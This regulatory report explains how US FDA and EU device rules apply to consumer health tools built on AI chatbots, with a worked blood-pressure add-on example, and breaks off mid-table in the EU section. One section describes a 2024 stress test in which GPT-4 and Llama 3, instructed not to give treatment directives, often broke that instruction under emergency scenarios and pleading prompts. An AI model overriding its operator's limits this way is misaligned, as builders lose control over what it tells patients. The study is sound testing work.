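# Consumer medical tools built on general-purpose AI chatbots: how they are regulated and who is responsible for them

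## What these tools are and which companies stand behind them

Consumer medical tools built on general-purpose AI chatbots answer the public's questions about symptoms, test results, medicines and treatment. Each tool combines a large language model, which its developer trained to write about almost any subject, with a layer that adapts the model for health questions. The US law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that earlier reference sites such as WebMD gave every reader the same articles, which humans had written and reviewed. The newer tools write a new answer for each user, sometimes using that user's medical records, and the answer can be plausible but wrong.

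Several companies may be involved in one tool, and their legal duties depend on what each of them does. The base model is the general-purpose model, and the base-model developer is the company that trains and supplies it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The platform is the chatbot service through which the public uses the model, such as ChatGPT or Claude. An add-on is a specialist layer on a platform, and its builder is whoever designs it and offers it to the public. One company can fill all of these roles.

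### How a general chatbot becomes a medical tool

The simplest part of such a tool is a set of written instructions in which the builder tells the model, in ordinary language, what subject to keep to, what tone to take and what to refuse. The platform gives the model these instructions along with the user's question. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, a help page on customised versions of the chatbot, says builders can also add files for the model to consult, tools such as web search, and connections to outside services. For a medical tool, the files might be drug leaflets or a treatment guideline. The model bases its answer on all of this material and on what it learned in training. A builder can set all of this up without programming skill.

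ChatGPT and Claude connect to health records through other companies. At launch, ChatGPT reached US medical records through b.well, which runs a network of patient data. Claude can use HealthEx, a startup that lets patients see all their electronic records in one place. Once connected, people can ask what a lab result means or how a number has changed over time, two examples an Anthropic product lead gave in Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026). The records may be out of date. OpenAI warns in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that a medication may stay on the list after the user has stopped taking it.

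The last part of the tool is usually a health-branded interface, consisting of a name, a description, a sidebar tab and some suggested questions. The interface doesn't change the base model, but it shapes what people think the tool is for, which matters legally.

A base-model developer can also train the model itself for health, as OpenAI does. By January 2026, more than 260 physicians had given OpenAI feedback on model answers over 600,000 times, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). A single product may run on more than one base model. When OpenAI opened its health feature to the US public in July 2026, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company called its strongest model yet for health.

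### A developer's own health mode

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space inside ChatGPT. It admitted a small group from a waiting list and excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. On 23 July it began opening the feature, by then called Health in ChatGPT, to US users aged 18 and over. It also stopped requiring people to visit the separate space, because more than 70% of health conversations among those with access had taken place outside it. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now draw on connected records in any conversation, including one about where to eat, which makes the medical tool harder to distinguish from the general chatbot.

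In mid-November, ChatGPT Health was still available only in the United States and only on the web, iPhone and iPad, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026). OpenAI had announced Mac and Android versions without giving release dates.

The company has described the product's purpose in much the same way since its January announcement, which said Health "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and was for understanding test results, preparing for appointments, planning diet and exercise, and weighing insurance options. Executives repeated at the July launch that it was not meant for diagnosis or treatment, Fierce Healthcare reported in *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

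Anthropic followed on 11 January 2026 with Claude for Healthcare. Much of it serves hospitals, insurers and health-technology companies, but Anthropic also announced that US subscribers to its paid Pro and Max plans could connect their medical records and lab results through HealthEx and Function, a lab-testing company, and their fitness data through Apple Health and Android Health Connect. Anthropic said the aim was to make conversations with doctors more productive, and that it had designed Claude to include disclaimers suited to the context and to direct users to health professionals for personal guidance. Epstein Becker Green reads both OpenAI and Anthropic as disclaiming diagnosis and treatment, though the explicit wording it quotes is OpenAI's.

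Neither company presents its consumer product as acting on a patient's behalf. Anthropic's head of healthcare, Syed Mohiuddin, told a conference in November 2026 that several steps separate conversational answers from autonomous action. Deans (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions* that Mohiuddin wanted checks on whether a system has enough reliable information and on how it responds when a user steers it towards a particular answer. He was giving his own view, not describing the company's product plans.

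Responsibility is easiest to trace in this arrangement because OpenAI trains the model, runs the platform and builds the health mode. A user with a complaint about an answer, like the Florida man who sued over ChatGPT's advice in 2026, has one obvious company to pursue. Outside firms supply the data, and users have some influence over the answers, since the January version let them add instructions for ChatGPT to avoid sensitive topics or frame its answers differently.

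### A third party's add-on on someone else's platform

Here an outside clinic, startup or private individual builds the tool. On ChatGPT, it has usually been a custom GPT, a configured version of the chatbot that the builder could publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. The builder chooses the name, description, instructions and reference files, and OpenAI controls nearly everything else. If OpenAI retires the model behind a custom GPT, it automatically moves the GPT to a similar current model. Builders cannot view the individual conversations people have with their GPTs, so they may never see a dangerous answer unless a user reports it. If an add-on sends a user's words to an outside service, OpenAI does not audit or control how that service uses or stores them.

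OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs and moving their creators to plugins, which also combine instructions, reference files and connected apps. People with personal accounts can no longer create or publish custom GPTs, although existing ones still work. For business customers on the Enterprise plan, the standard retirement date is 11 December 2026, but custom GPTs will keep running in some workspaces until February 2027. Medical plugins raise the same question of who is responsible for what, because control is still divided between the builder and the platform.

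### A separate app that calls the base model

A company can also bypass the chatbot platform by building its own website or app and sending each question to a base model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's. The user sees only the app's brand. In a brief search, Chu, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep*, found more than ten such services, all marketing "AI doctors" for diagnosis and treatment. One was Doctronic, which called itself a "private and personal AI-powered doctor", whereas OpenAI describes its own tool as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Doctronic had logged over 2.6 million conversations by late 2024. By summer 2026 its AI was renewing prescriptions autonomously in Utah, according to *Doctor Who?*, a newsletter from the digital-health firm Rock Health.

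Patients may also get these tools through another company that wrote none of the software. For example, Counsel Health sells Counsel Studio, which lets health plans and consumer brands embed physician-supervised AI care in their own products.

| | Developer's own health mode | Third party's add-on | Separate app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Health in ChatGPT | A custom GPT or plugin | Doctronic |
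| Who trains and updates the base model | The developer | The base-model developer | The base-model developer |
| Who runs the service the user opens | The developer | The platform | The builder |
| Who writes the instructions and picks the reference files | The developer | The builder | The builder |
| Who chooses the name and the advertised purpose | The developer | The builder, within the platform's rules | The builder |
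| Who holds the conversations | The developer | The platform | The builder, and possibly the base-model developer |

### How many people use them

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week. By July its figure was more than 300 million. The company based the first figure on an analysis of de-identified conversations. Both figures include questions ranging from lab results to building a healthier routine, so they do not measure how many people were asking what to do about an illness. They also cover ChatGPT as a whole. The dedicated health mode had only just opened its waiting list in January, so practically all of the 230 million were using the general chatbot.

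A Rock Health survey found that 32% of US adults used an AI chatbot for health information, double the share of a year earlier. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* cites a January 2026 survey of Americans who use AI for this purpose. It found that 84% use ChatGPT and 49% use Google's Gemini, so many evidently use more than one chatbot.

### The study of 1,055 customised health chatbots

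The best count of third-party add-ons comes from Chu and colleagues, who found 1,055 custom GPTs with a health-related purpose when they searched the GPT Store from 2 to 6 September 2024. Of these, 589 were for patients, 128 for health professionals and 338 for both. Psychology accounted for 587 and general medicine for 247. The researchers found none of them on the lists of approved or registered devices kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union or Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration.

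Chu and colleagues also found that 624 of the chatbots, or 59%, had a professional title such as "doctor", "nurse" or "therapist" in the name or description. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026), a study of how EU law applies to patient chatbots, cites this figure as the share "impersonating the role of a medical expert", but Chu and colleagues wrote only that the titles suggested such a role. Their method probably raised the share as well, because more than half of their search terms were themselves professional titles. Some of the chatbots they counted also qualified the title. The most popular of all, for example, was named "Therapist • Psychologist (non-medical therapy)".

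That chatbot accounted for over 200,000 of the roughly 360,000 conversations held with all 1,055 chatbots. The ten most popular made up more than 80% of the total, and only 36 had passed 1,000 conversations.

The researchers questioned the top ten chatbots about their status and evidence but did not test whether they gave good medical answers. Two refused to answer. None of the other eight cited specific research showing that it was safe, and seven gave arguments that they needed no regulatory approval. Those replies are weak evidence of what the builders believed, since a language model generated them on the spot.

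A builder whose tool is missing from the device lists has not necessarily broken the law. Chu and colleagues say that a chatbot that only provides information may need no approval, and they do not think every tool they found requires regulation. The market has also changed since their count. OpenAI no longer lets people create custom GPTs from personal accounts, which anyone could once use to publish one, and the largest developers now offer their own health modes. Marsfeldt and colleagues were still relying on the 2024 figures in November 2026.

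### What "medical device" and "intended use" mean

Whether a tool needs approval depends first on whether it is a medical device, which is a product that the law treats as intended for diagnosis, treatment, prevention or a similar medical purpose. Software can qualify by itself, and the phone that runs it does not become a medical device as a result.

Marsfeldt and colleagues illustrate the idea with a flat wooden stick, which is a food accessory when sold for making ice lollies but a medical device when sold for holding down a patient's tongue during an examination. Only the purpose differs. Lawyers call this purpose the intended use, or in EU law the "intended purpose". The maker declares it, but regulators make their own assessment and can consider other evidence besides the maker's claims, so a line in the terms of service may not settle the matter. The United States and Europe apply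 the idea through different legal tests.

The comparison with a stick in a doctor's drawer is imperfect, because the stick does one job and a chatbot will attempt almost any question. Marsfeldt and colleagues observe that the more a chatbot tailors its replies to the user, the harder it becomes to separate general health information from medical advice for a particular patient. Epstein Becker Green also notes that connecting a user's records blurs this distinction, because answers based on a person's full history come closer to what a regulator might regard as medical advice.

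### An example: an add-on about blood-pressure medicines

Suppose that a small company builds an add-on about blood-pressure medicines and offers it to the public on a chatbot platform that another firm owns. The company writes the instructions, uploads a set of drug leaflets and chooses the name. It had no part in training the base model. It could build the add-on in three versions:

- Version A explains what a medicine does. A user asks about amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug, and reads that it relaxes the blood vessels and can cause swollen ankles. Anyone who asks gets much the same answer.
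- Version B interprets the user's own readings. The user types in a week of measurements from a home monitor, averaging 152 over 94, and the add-on replies that this is above the usual target and that the medicine may not be controlling the pressure well enough.
- Version C tells the user to change the dose. Given the same readings, it advises going from 5 milligrams a day to 10.

All three versions could run on the same base model, with the same leaflets and screen. They differ by a few lines of instructions, so the company could turn Version A into Version C in an afternoon. Version A could also accidentally do what Version C does if a user pastes in a week of readings and asks whether to take a second tablet, and the model answers.

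## Deciding whether the tool is a medical device in the United States

US law may treat Version A of the blood-pressure add-on much like a drug leaflet and Version C as a medical device. A device maker must register with the FDA, follow its rules on labelling and manufacturing quality, report certain harms and, for many products, get the agency's permission before selling. The maker is responsible for working out whether these duties apply.

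The decision comes down to four questions:

1. Does the maker intend the software for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment?
2. If so, has Congress excluded this kind of software from the definition of a device? The exclusion that matters most here is the clinical decision support exemption, which covers some software that advises health professionals.
3. Is the software a general wellness product, meaning a low-risk product for healthy living?
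4. Has the FDA announced enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software of this kind?

If the software has a medical purpose and the answer to all the other questions is no, it is a device that the FDA expects to regulate.

A maker has to apply the test to each function of a product. The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online guide that covers the same questions in seven steps, also does this. One add-on might explain a drug, chart readings and suggest a dose, and perhaps only the dose suggestion would be a device function. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may not regulate the other functions as devices just because they are in the same product as a device function. It may still consider how they affect the safety and effectiveness of the device function.

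### The definition of a device

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device. The definition begins with physical things, such as an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine", but extends to any "similar or related article", which is how it covers software. Its maker must also intend people to use it to diagnose a disease or another condition, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The last of these matters less for a tool that only supplies words.

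These terms are broad. For example, deciding that someone has high blood pressure is diagnosis, and choosing a drug for it is treatment. Lowering the pressure without curing the cause is arguably mitigation, and lowering it to avoid a stroke is prevention. The definition does not depend on whether the software uses AI, how accurate it is or whether the user pays.

The definition also includes "any component, part, or accessory" of a device, which could make the base model a device too. In an earlier paper on generative AI, the FDA noted that such products may "query models that are not themselves medical devices". An add-on can therefore be a device even if the general model it uses is not.

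### Evidence of intended use

Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends heavily on the meaning of "intended", because a chatbot can do many things its maker never advertised. Under 21 CFR 801.4, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), intended use refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. Regulators infer that intent from several kinds of evidence.

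The most obvious evidence is what the company and its representatives say in labels, advertisements and other statements. For an add-on, that would include its name, its description in the platform's store and the sample questions on its opening screen.

Under the rule, "the design or composition of the article" can also show intent. Instructions for the model to prompt users for a week of blood-pressure readings and an uploaded dosing table are both evidence of this kind.

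The last kind of evidence is the circumstances of distribution, which can include the company's knowledge that people are using the product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. Under the rule, if the FDA has already authorised a device or exempted it from premarket notification, the firm does not acquire a new intended use "based solely" on knowing that health care providers use the device that way. This limit appears not to cover a consumer chatbot that has no authorisation and is used by patients.

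Under the regulation, intent "may" be shown in these ways. The regulation doesn't rank the evidence or specify how many off-label conversations would be enough to show intent.

A product's intended use can also change as it passes from one company to another. A seller who intends a different use from the supplier's must provide labelling for that use. By the same reasoning, a builder who offers a general model to the public as a blood-pressure adviser gives it a new intended use, whatever the base-model developer wrote in its terms of service.

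### The clinical decision support exemption

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed five kinds of software function from the definition of a device. One exclusion covers administrative work in health care facilities and another covers healthy living. Two more cover electronic patient records and the storage or display of laboratory results, but neither applies when the maker intends the software "to interpret or analyze" the data. A consumer tool that connects to medical records can therefore qualify if it displays a potassium result beside general background on the test, but probably not if it tells a user what her result means for her.

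The fifth is the clinical decision support exemption. Software must meet all four of its conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains one by one:

| Key words of the statute | What the FDA takes them to require |
|---|---|
| Not for analysing "a medical image", a signal from a diagnostic test or "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system" | The software may not work from scans, heart traces or continuous glucose readings. A single blood-pressure result is acceptable. |
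| For "displaying, analyzing, or printing medical information" | The input is the kind of information that clinicians use in care, such as symptoms, test results, drug labels and guidelines. |
| For "supporting or providing recommendations to a health care professional" | The user is a licensed, registered or certified professional, and the software informs that person's judgment without replacing it. |
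| For enabling the professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations" | The professional can see what the advice rests on and has time to check it, which rules out urgent decisions. |

Patient-facing tools fail the third condition because a patient is not a health care professional. The fourth condition does not fit them either, because it depends on someone trained to check the software's reasoning. The FDA cares about that check partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion.

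The same answer can have a different legal status depending on who reads it. The FDA says software can be exempt if, for example, it uses a patient's diagnosis to show a health care professional the current treatment guidelines for hypertension. Its examples of device software include a tool that calculates an insulin dose for a person with diabetes from meals, blood glucose and planned exercise. One reason it gives is that the tool "is not intended for an HCP" (health care professional).

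Software that falls outside the exemption is a device only if it also meets the basic definition. In its guidance, the FDA writes without that qualification that functions which give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". The sentence comes from a discussion of recommendations about prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and it makes sense only for advice of that kind. An app that recommends a book about the heart, for example, would not be a device for that reason. The guidance is non-binding, but a company that ignores it risks enforcement by the FDA.

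### The general wellness policy

A company might instead present its tool as a wellness product. Congress excluded software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", but only if it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) also covers products that link a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease, provided the link is well established and the product is low-risk. These products may claim that healthy choices "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it.

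According to a table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, software in the first group is not a device, while software that mentions a chronic disease is covered only by the FDA's enforcement discretion.

In the FDA's examples, a product may promote exercise as a way to reduce the risk of high blood pressure, or track calories because a balanced diet may help someone live well with the condition. A chatbot could give similar advice about salt and walking.

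The FDA rules out products that guide treatment or supply "outputs used to make treatment decisions (e.g., medication dosing)", as well as diagnostic thresholds, such as the reading at which a doctor would diagnose hypertension. A product may suggest that a user see a professional when a value falls outside a wellness range, but it may not name a disease or call the value abnormal.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), lawyers at a firm that advises device companies, find parts of this hard to follow. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, they point out that the FDA allows validated clinical values in one passage and prohibits clinical thresholds in another. They also expect confusion if a product tells people to seek medical advice without saying why. The passage mainly concerns wearables that measure the body, so it is unclear how strictly the FDA would apply it to a chatbot that only comments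 on numbers the user types in.

### Enforcement discretion for other software

The FDA has chosen not to enforce the device rules against a good deal of other patient software. On one of its web pages the FDA lists 19 examples, and several of them resemble things that people ask chatbots to do:

- going through a checklist of common symptoms to produce a list of possible conditions and advice on when to see a professional
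- using a symptom questionnaire to recommend the right type of health care facility
- keeping track of medicines and sending reminders
- recording blood pressure and showing trends over time
- reporting side effects and drug interactions on the basis of a patient's age, diagnosis and current medicines.

The FDA's *Does the Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications Guidance Apply* sets the general boundary, which covers software that helps patients manage their own condition "without providing specific treatment or treatment suggestions". The agency set it there because it considers this software a lower risk to the public.

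Software on the list may still legally be a medical device. The FDA has said only that it does not intend to act, and it can change that position. The list is not exhaustive, so the FDA may treat a product that is not on it the same way.

The FDA's examples are harder to apply to chatbots because they describe software with a narrow purpose. A symptom checklist asks set questions, and its maker can inspect every possible result. A language model can respond to the same symptoms with a list of conditions, then recommend a drug if the user asks for one. The examples don't show whether the FDA would treat the whole conversation as a symptom checker or focus on the drug recommendation.

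### What the January 2026 guidances changed

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support and its 2019 guidance on general wellness. Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size.

The most important change to the decision support guidance is that the FDA now exercises enforcement discretion for software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition of the exemption. Under the 2022 text, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA also dropped a statement that risk scores always count as device outputs. Software may now predict a patient's future cardiovascular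 risk for a doctor without FDA review, but not the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. Makers can also now explain their methods to doctors in less detail.

None of this helps a tool for patients, because software qualifies for the single-answer policy only if it meets the other conditions, including that its user is a health professional. When the FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January with what it called a minor correction, it kept the sentence that classifies recommendations to patients as device functions. It also said that its existing policies on patient software still apply.

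The wellness guidance did change how the FDA treats some consumer products. The agency had earlier sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, arguing that estimating blood pressure was "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Under the new guidance, a non-invasive wearable can estimate blood pressure as a wellness product if its maker avoids medical claims and has validated the values. The change may help a chatbot that discusses these numbers in terms of sleep or exercise, but it does not help one that uses them to assess a medicine.

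Law firms describe the changes very differently. Sheppard Mullin calls them a "significant shift" in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). McDermott's headline, *FDA loosens the reins*, suggests a similar view, but the firm also notes that the FDA left its policies on software for patients and caregivers in place. In *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, Honigman describes more flexibility in certain areas but no wholesale revision. Covington likewise sees no "fundamental deregulatory shift" in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

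The disagreement arises partly because the writers had different products in mind. The rules became looser for wearables and for software that doctors use, but did not change for chatbots that advise patients about treatment. Neither guidance document mentions chatbots, and AI appears only in a list of methods that decision support software might use.

### Whether health chatbots are already devices

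*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law and written by one of its student fellows and a Harvard law student, argues that ChatGPT Health already meets the definition of a medical device. OpenAI says the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but the writers argue that this does not settle the matter because the FDA can look at design and actual use. They say people will predictably use the chatbot to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor. If OpenAI does nothing to stop them, the writers treat the missing guardrails as a deliberate design choice, and therefore as evidence that OpenAI intends the product for diagnosis.

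The case against treating these tools as devices starts from the purposes that companies declare, such as helping people prepare for a doctor's appointment. There is also a practical argument that device rules could delay or remove a source of information that hundreds of millions of people use. The FDA has some sympathy with this practical argument, and says in its decision support guidance that it supports "increased access" to safe and effective tools for people who are not health professionals.

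The regulation supports the Petrie-Flom analysis of how much weight a disclaimer carries. A product's design and known uses can also show intent, so the disclaimer on a launch page is only one piece of evidence. OpenAI knows that people ask about their health, because it publishes figures on this use. Its disclaimer mentions only diagnosis and treatment, while the statute also lists cure, mitigation and prevention.

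Their argument about guardrails is weaker. A company may leave a general product unrestricted because it is general. Their reasoning would also make a search engine a device once its owner noticed that people were looking up symptoms. The WHOOP episode also suggests that the FDA has become less willing to infer a medical purpose from what a product can do, though the agency's wellness guidance still counts a product's functionality and user interface as evidence, along with its advertising.

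The paper also goes too far in arguing that a single diagnostic function could bring ChatGPT Health as a whole under the FDA's authority, because the statute keeps the other functions out of device regulation. The argument would be stronger if it focused on explaining a user's own laboratory results. OpenAI advertises this use, the answer is specific to the patient, and the exclusion for displaying test results does not cover interpreting them. Help with choosing insurance has no comparable medical purpose.

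They conclude that the FDA "should be obligated" to act. They may be right as a matter of policy, but the statute expressly preserves the agency's power to exercise enforcement discretion over any device. Neither access nor usefulness affects whether a product meets the definition of a device, but access is a good reason for the FDA to use that discretion when a device is low-risk.

Under the legal text, some functions of a health chatbot are probably device functions despite the disclaimers, particularly those that interpret a person's own results or recommend treatment. The case for treating an entire general chatbot as a device is much weaker. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the use of generative AI for patient information, reports that the public increasingly uses general models for clinical decisions even though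 developers say people should not.

### The 2024 test of device-like answers

In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether a builder can keep a tool outside the definition of a medical device by instructing the model not to behave like one. They used the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3, which are now several generations old.

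The researchers told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office without FDA authorisation. They said it could support a professional's judgment but must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency. They then asked about preventive care for a patient, followed by an emergency such as sepsis, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they sent a plea written as a desperate intern who did not know what to do. They ran scenarios from five medical specialties five times each, which gave 25 answers per model to each kind of request.

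| Request | GPT-4 answers that broke the rule | Llama 3 answers that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the "desperate intern" | 80% | 36% |

The zero for Llama 3 slightly understates how often it produced device-like advice, because in four of its preventive care answers it began to give such advice and then replaced the text with a refusal.

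Some of the advice that broke the rule could have helped the patient. For example, any bystander should give naloxone for an opioid overdose, but a model that followed its instructions perfectly would have withheld that advice. Weissman and colleagues report that all the suggestions were clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their table, where Llama 3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose.

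The test is weak evidence of how often a current model would break such a rule. It also used the conditions for professional software, but the researchers noted that a decision support tool for patients would be a device whatever it answered. Written instructions alone failed to control what the model did, which is the useful finding for a builder. An add-on's instructions are evidence of what its builder intended, but the builder still has to check how the add-on answers.

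### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it, on subjects including risk, evidence before launch, monitoring after launch and AI agents. The discussion paper also raises the idea of a foundation model master file, which a base-model developer could use to give the FDA information for device makers to refer to.

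The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. The agency says on the paper's web page that it is not draft or final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper therefore neither gives a company permission to launch a product nor sets rules that the company could break.

The FDA's discussion paper also does not settle which functions are devices. Its grid for rating the risk of a function applies to devices that use generative AI and does not identify which functions are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) quotes the paper's statement that some or all of the current health uses of generative AI "may not be functions that are the focus of FDA's device regulatory oversight". This could mean that such functions fall outside the definition of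 a device, or that they are devices the FDA chooses not to oversee.

Comments on the paper closed on 19 October. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. Covington thinks that guidance could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance documents followed years later. In the meantime, companies learned what the agency would accept from its decisions on individual products.

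### UpDoc's cleared product

In a letter dated 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared software from the company UpDoc that talks to patients with type 2 diabetes about their medication. UpDoc announced the clearance on 25 June 2026. The company describes the product as the first medical device software with a patient-facing large language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. But MedTech Dive reported after the August discussion paper that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless MedTech Dive did not count UpDoc's conversational feature or did not consider the product to be on the market.

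UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The clearance covers software that carries out a treatment plan specified by a health care provider. Patients enter their data by voice or chat and receive new instructions under that plan.

UpDoc's job is much narrower than that of a consumer chatbot asked what dose to take, because the provider has set the plan before the conversation begins. The clearance shows that a patient-facing product with a language model can get through the FDA's existing process, at least when a clinician has made the main treatment decisions. It does not cover a general chatbot that offers similar advice, or another company's product built on the same base model.

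### Classifying the three versions of the add-on

All three versions of the blood-pressure add-on are for patients, so the clinical decision support exemption does not apply. The general wellness policy does not apply either, because the add-on deals with medicines for a disease.

| | Version A: explains a medicine | Version B: interprets the user's readings | Version C: tells the user to change the dose |
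|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a medical purpose? | Arguable | Probably | Yes |
| Does enforcement discretion cover it? | Very probably, if it is needed | Uncertain | No |
| Likely result | The FDA does not regulate it | Probably a device, but the FDA may not act | A device that the FDA expects to regulate |

Version A tells everyone roughly the same things about amlodipine, much as a drug leaflet does. It is debatable whether such general information is intended for use in treatment, but the answer hardly affects the company because the FDA already exercises enforcement discretion over software that does more, such as reporting side effects and interactions for a particular patient's medicines.

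Version B is harder to classify. The FDA's list includes recording blood pressure and showing trends. It also includes "comparison of vital signs" but doesn't specify what a maker may compare them with. Version B compares the user's average with a treatment target and suggests the medicine may not be working. The company could argue that this helps patients manage their condition without suggesting a treatment. The FDA could reply that telling people their drug is failing amounts to assessing their treatment, and that most of them will take it as a reason to change something. Both readings are plausible. The company could reduce the risk by having the add-on show the trend and suggest discussing it with a pharmacist or doctor, without judging whether the drug is working.

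If a doctor were the user, Version B might well qualify for the exemption. A week of home readings would probably not count as a forbidden "pattern", because one of the FDA's examples involves daily blood-pressure measurements and the FDA does not object to it for that reason. The software would still have to show the doctor the basis for its conclusion.

Version C is almost certainly a medical device. Raising a patient's dose from 5 milligrams to 10 is a specific treatment recommendation, so the FDA's policy for self-management software doesn't cover it. The closest official example is the insulin calculator. Insulin decisions are more urgent, but the calculator also failed to qualify for the exemption because its user was a patient, and that alone would disqualify Version C. The company would need to go to the FDA before launch. UpDoc's clearance would be only a partial guide because no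 clinician has set the plan that Version C follows.

Version A can still create a regulatory problem if it answers a user's question about changing the dose. A single answer is weak evidence that the company intended to offer dosing advice. The evidence is much stronger if complaints or the company's own tests show that the add-on regularly gives such answers and the company leaves it unchanged.

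## Deciding whether the tool is a medical device in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a company first has to decide whether its tool is a medical device, a step called qualification. If it is, the company then works out the tool's risk class, a step called classification. The class determines how much evidence the company needs and who checks it. The rules for both steps are in the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which applies in every member state.

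EU rules for software that advises patients are often stricter than US rules. The EU has no equivalent of the FDA's published list of software it chooses not to regulate, and very little advice-giving software fits in the EU's lowest risk class.

### The definition of a device and its intended purpose

The MDR's definition of a medical device explicitly includes software. A product qualifies if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease". The US definition does not list monitoring, prediction or prognosis.

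Under the regulation, a tool's intended purpose is what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions for use, in promotional or sales material and in the clinical evaluation. In the United States, the product's design and the company's knowledge of how people use it can also be evidence of its purpose. A disclaimer therefore seems more useful in Europe, at least in theory. However, advertising that the tool will explain a user's test results is also a statement of purpose, and a disclaimer elsewhere does not cancel it.

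The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which has representatives from every member state, publishes the main guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11. The current revision came out on 17 June 2025 (European Commission, *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*, 2025). In *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, Sobande (2025) found that it adds useful clarifications, including on AI, but makes no substantive changes. The guidance is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

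The MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), a May 2025 draft of the revision, sets out five steps. A company relying on one of the draft's examples should check that example against the published version.

1. Is the product software, meaning instructions that turn input data into output data?
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, or does it control one? If so, the company assesses it in connection with that device.
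3. Does it do more with data than store, archive, transmit or simply search it?
4. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it have a medical purpose listed in the definition?

A health chatbot easily passes the first and third steps because it writes new text instead of retrieving a record. For a tool that only gives information, the fourth step, whether the software benefits individual patients, matters most. The MDCG's examples of software that does not include scientific literature, medical atlases and generic treatment pathways, but software that recommends an insulin dose to a patient is a device. The same rule applies whether the reader is a patient or a doctor, so there is no equivalent here to the US exemption for professional software.

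A tool's risk of harm does not affect whether it qualifies as a medical device, so dangerous advice does not make a fitness app a device, and a medical tool is still covered by the rules even if it is harmless.

MDCG guidance also covers software that runs inside another product, as an add-on does on a chatbot platform. The add-on can be a device even if the platform is not. Its manufacturer must define the device's boundaries and include the platform's interface when evaluating the add-on's usability and clinical performance. A small builder may find this difficult because the platform's operator can redesign that interface at any time.

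A tool that interprets laboratory results may come under a separate regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, which has its own risk classes. A tool that interprets readings from a home blood-pressure monitor falls under the MDR.

### Rule 11 and the four risk classes

The MDR has 22 classification rules, and Rule 11 usually determines the class of software. Software is in class IIa if it provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health.

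Under a separate part of the rule, software that only monitors the body is class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is class I.

| Class | Example | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
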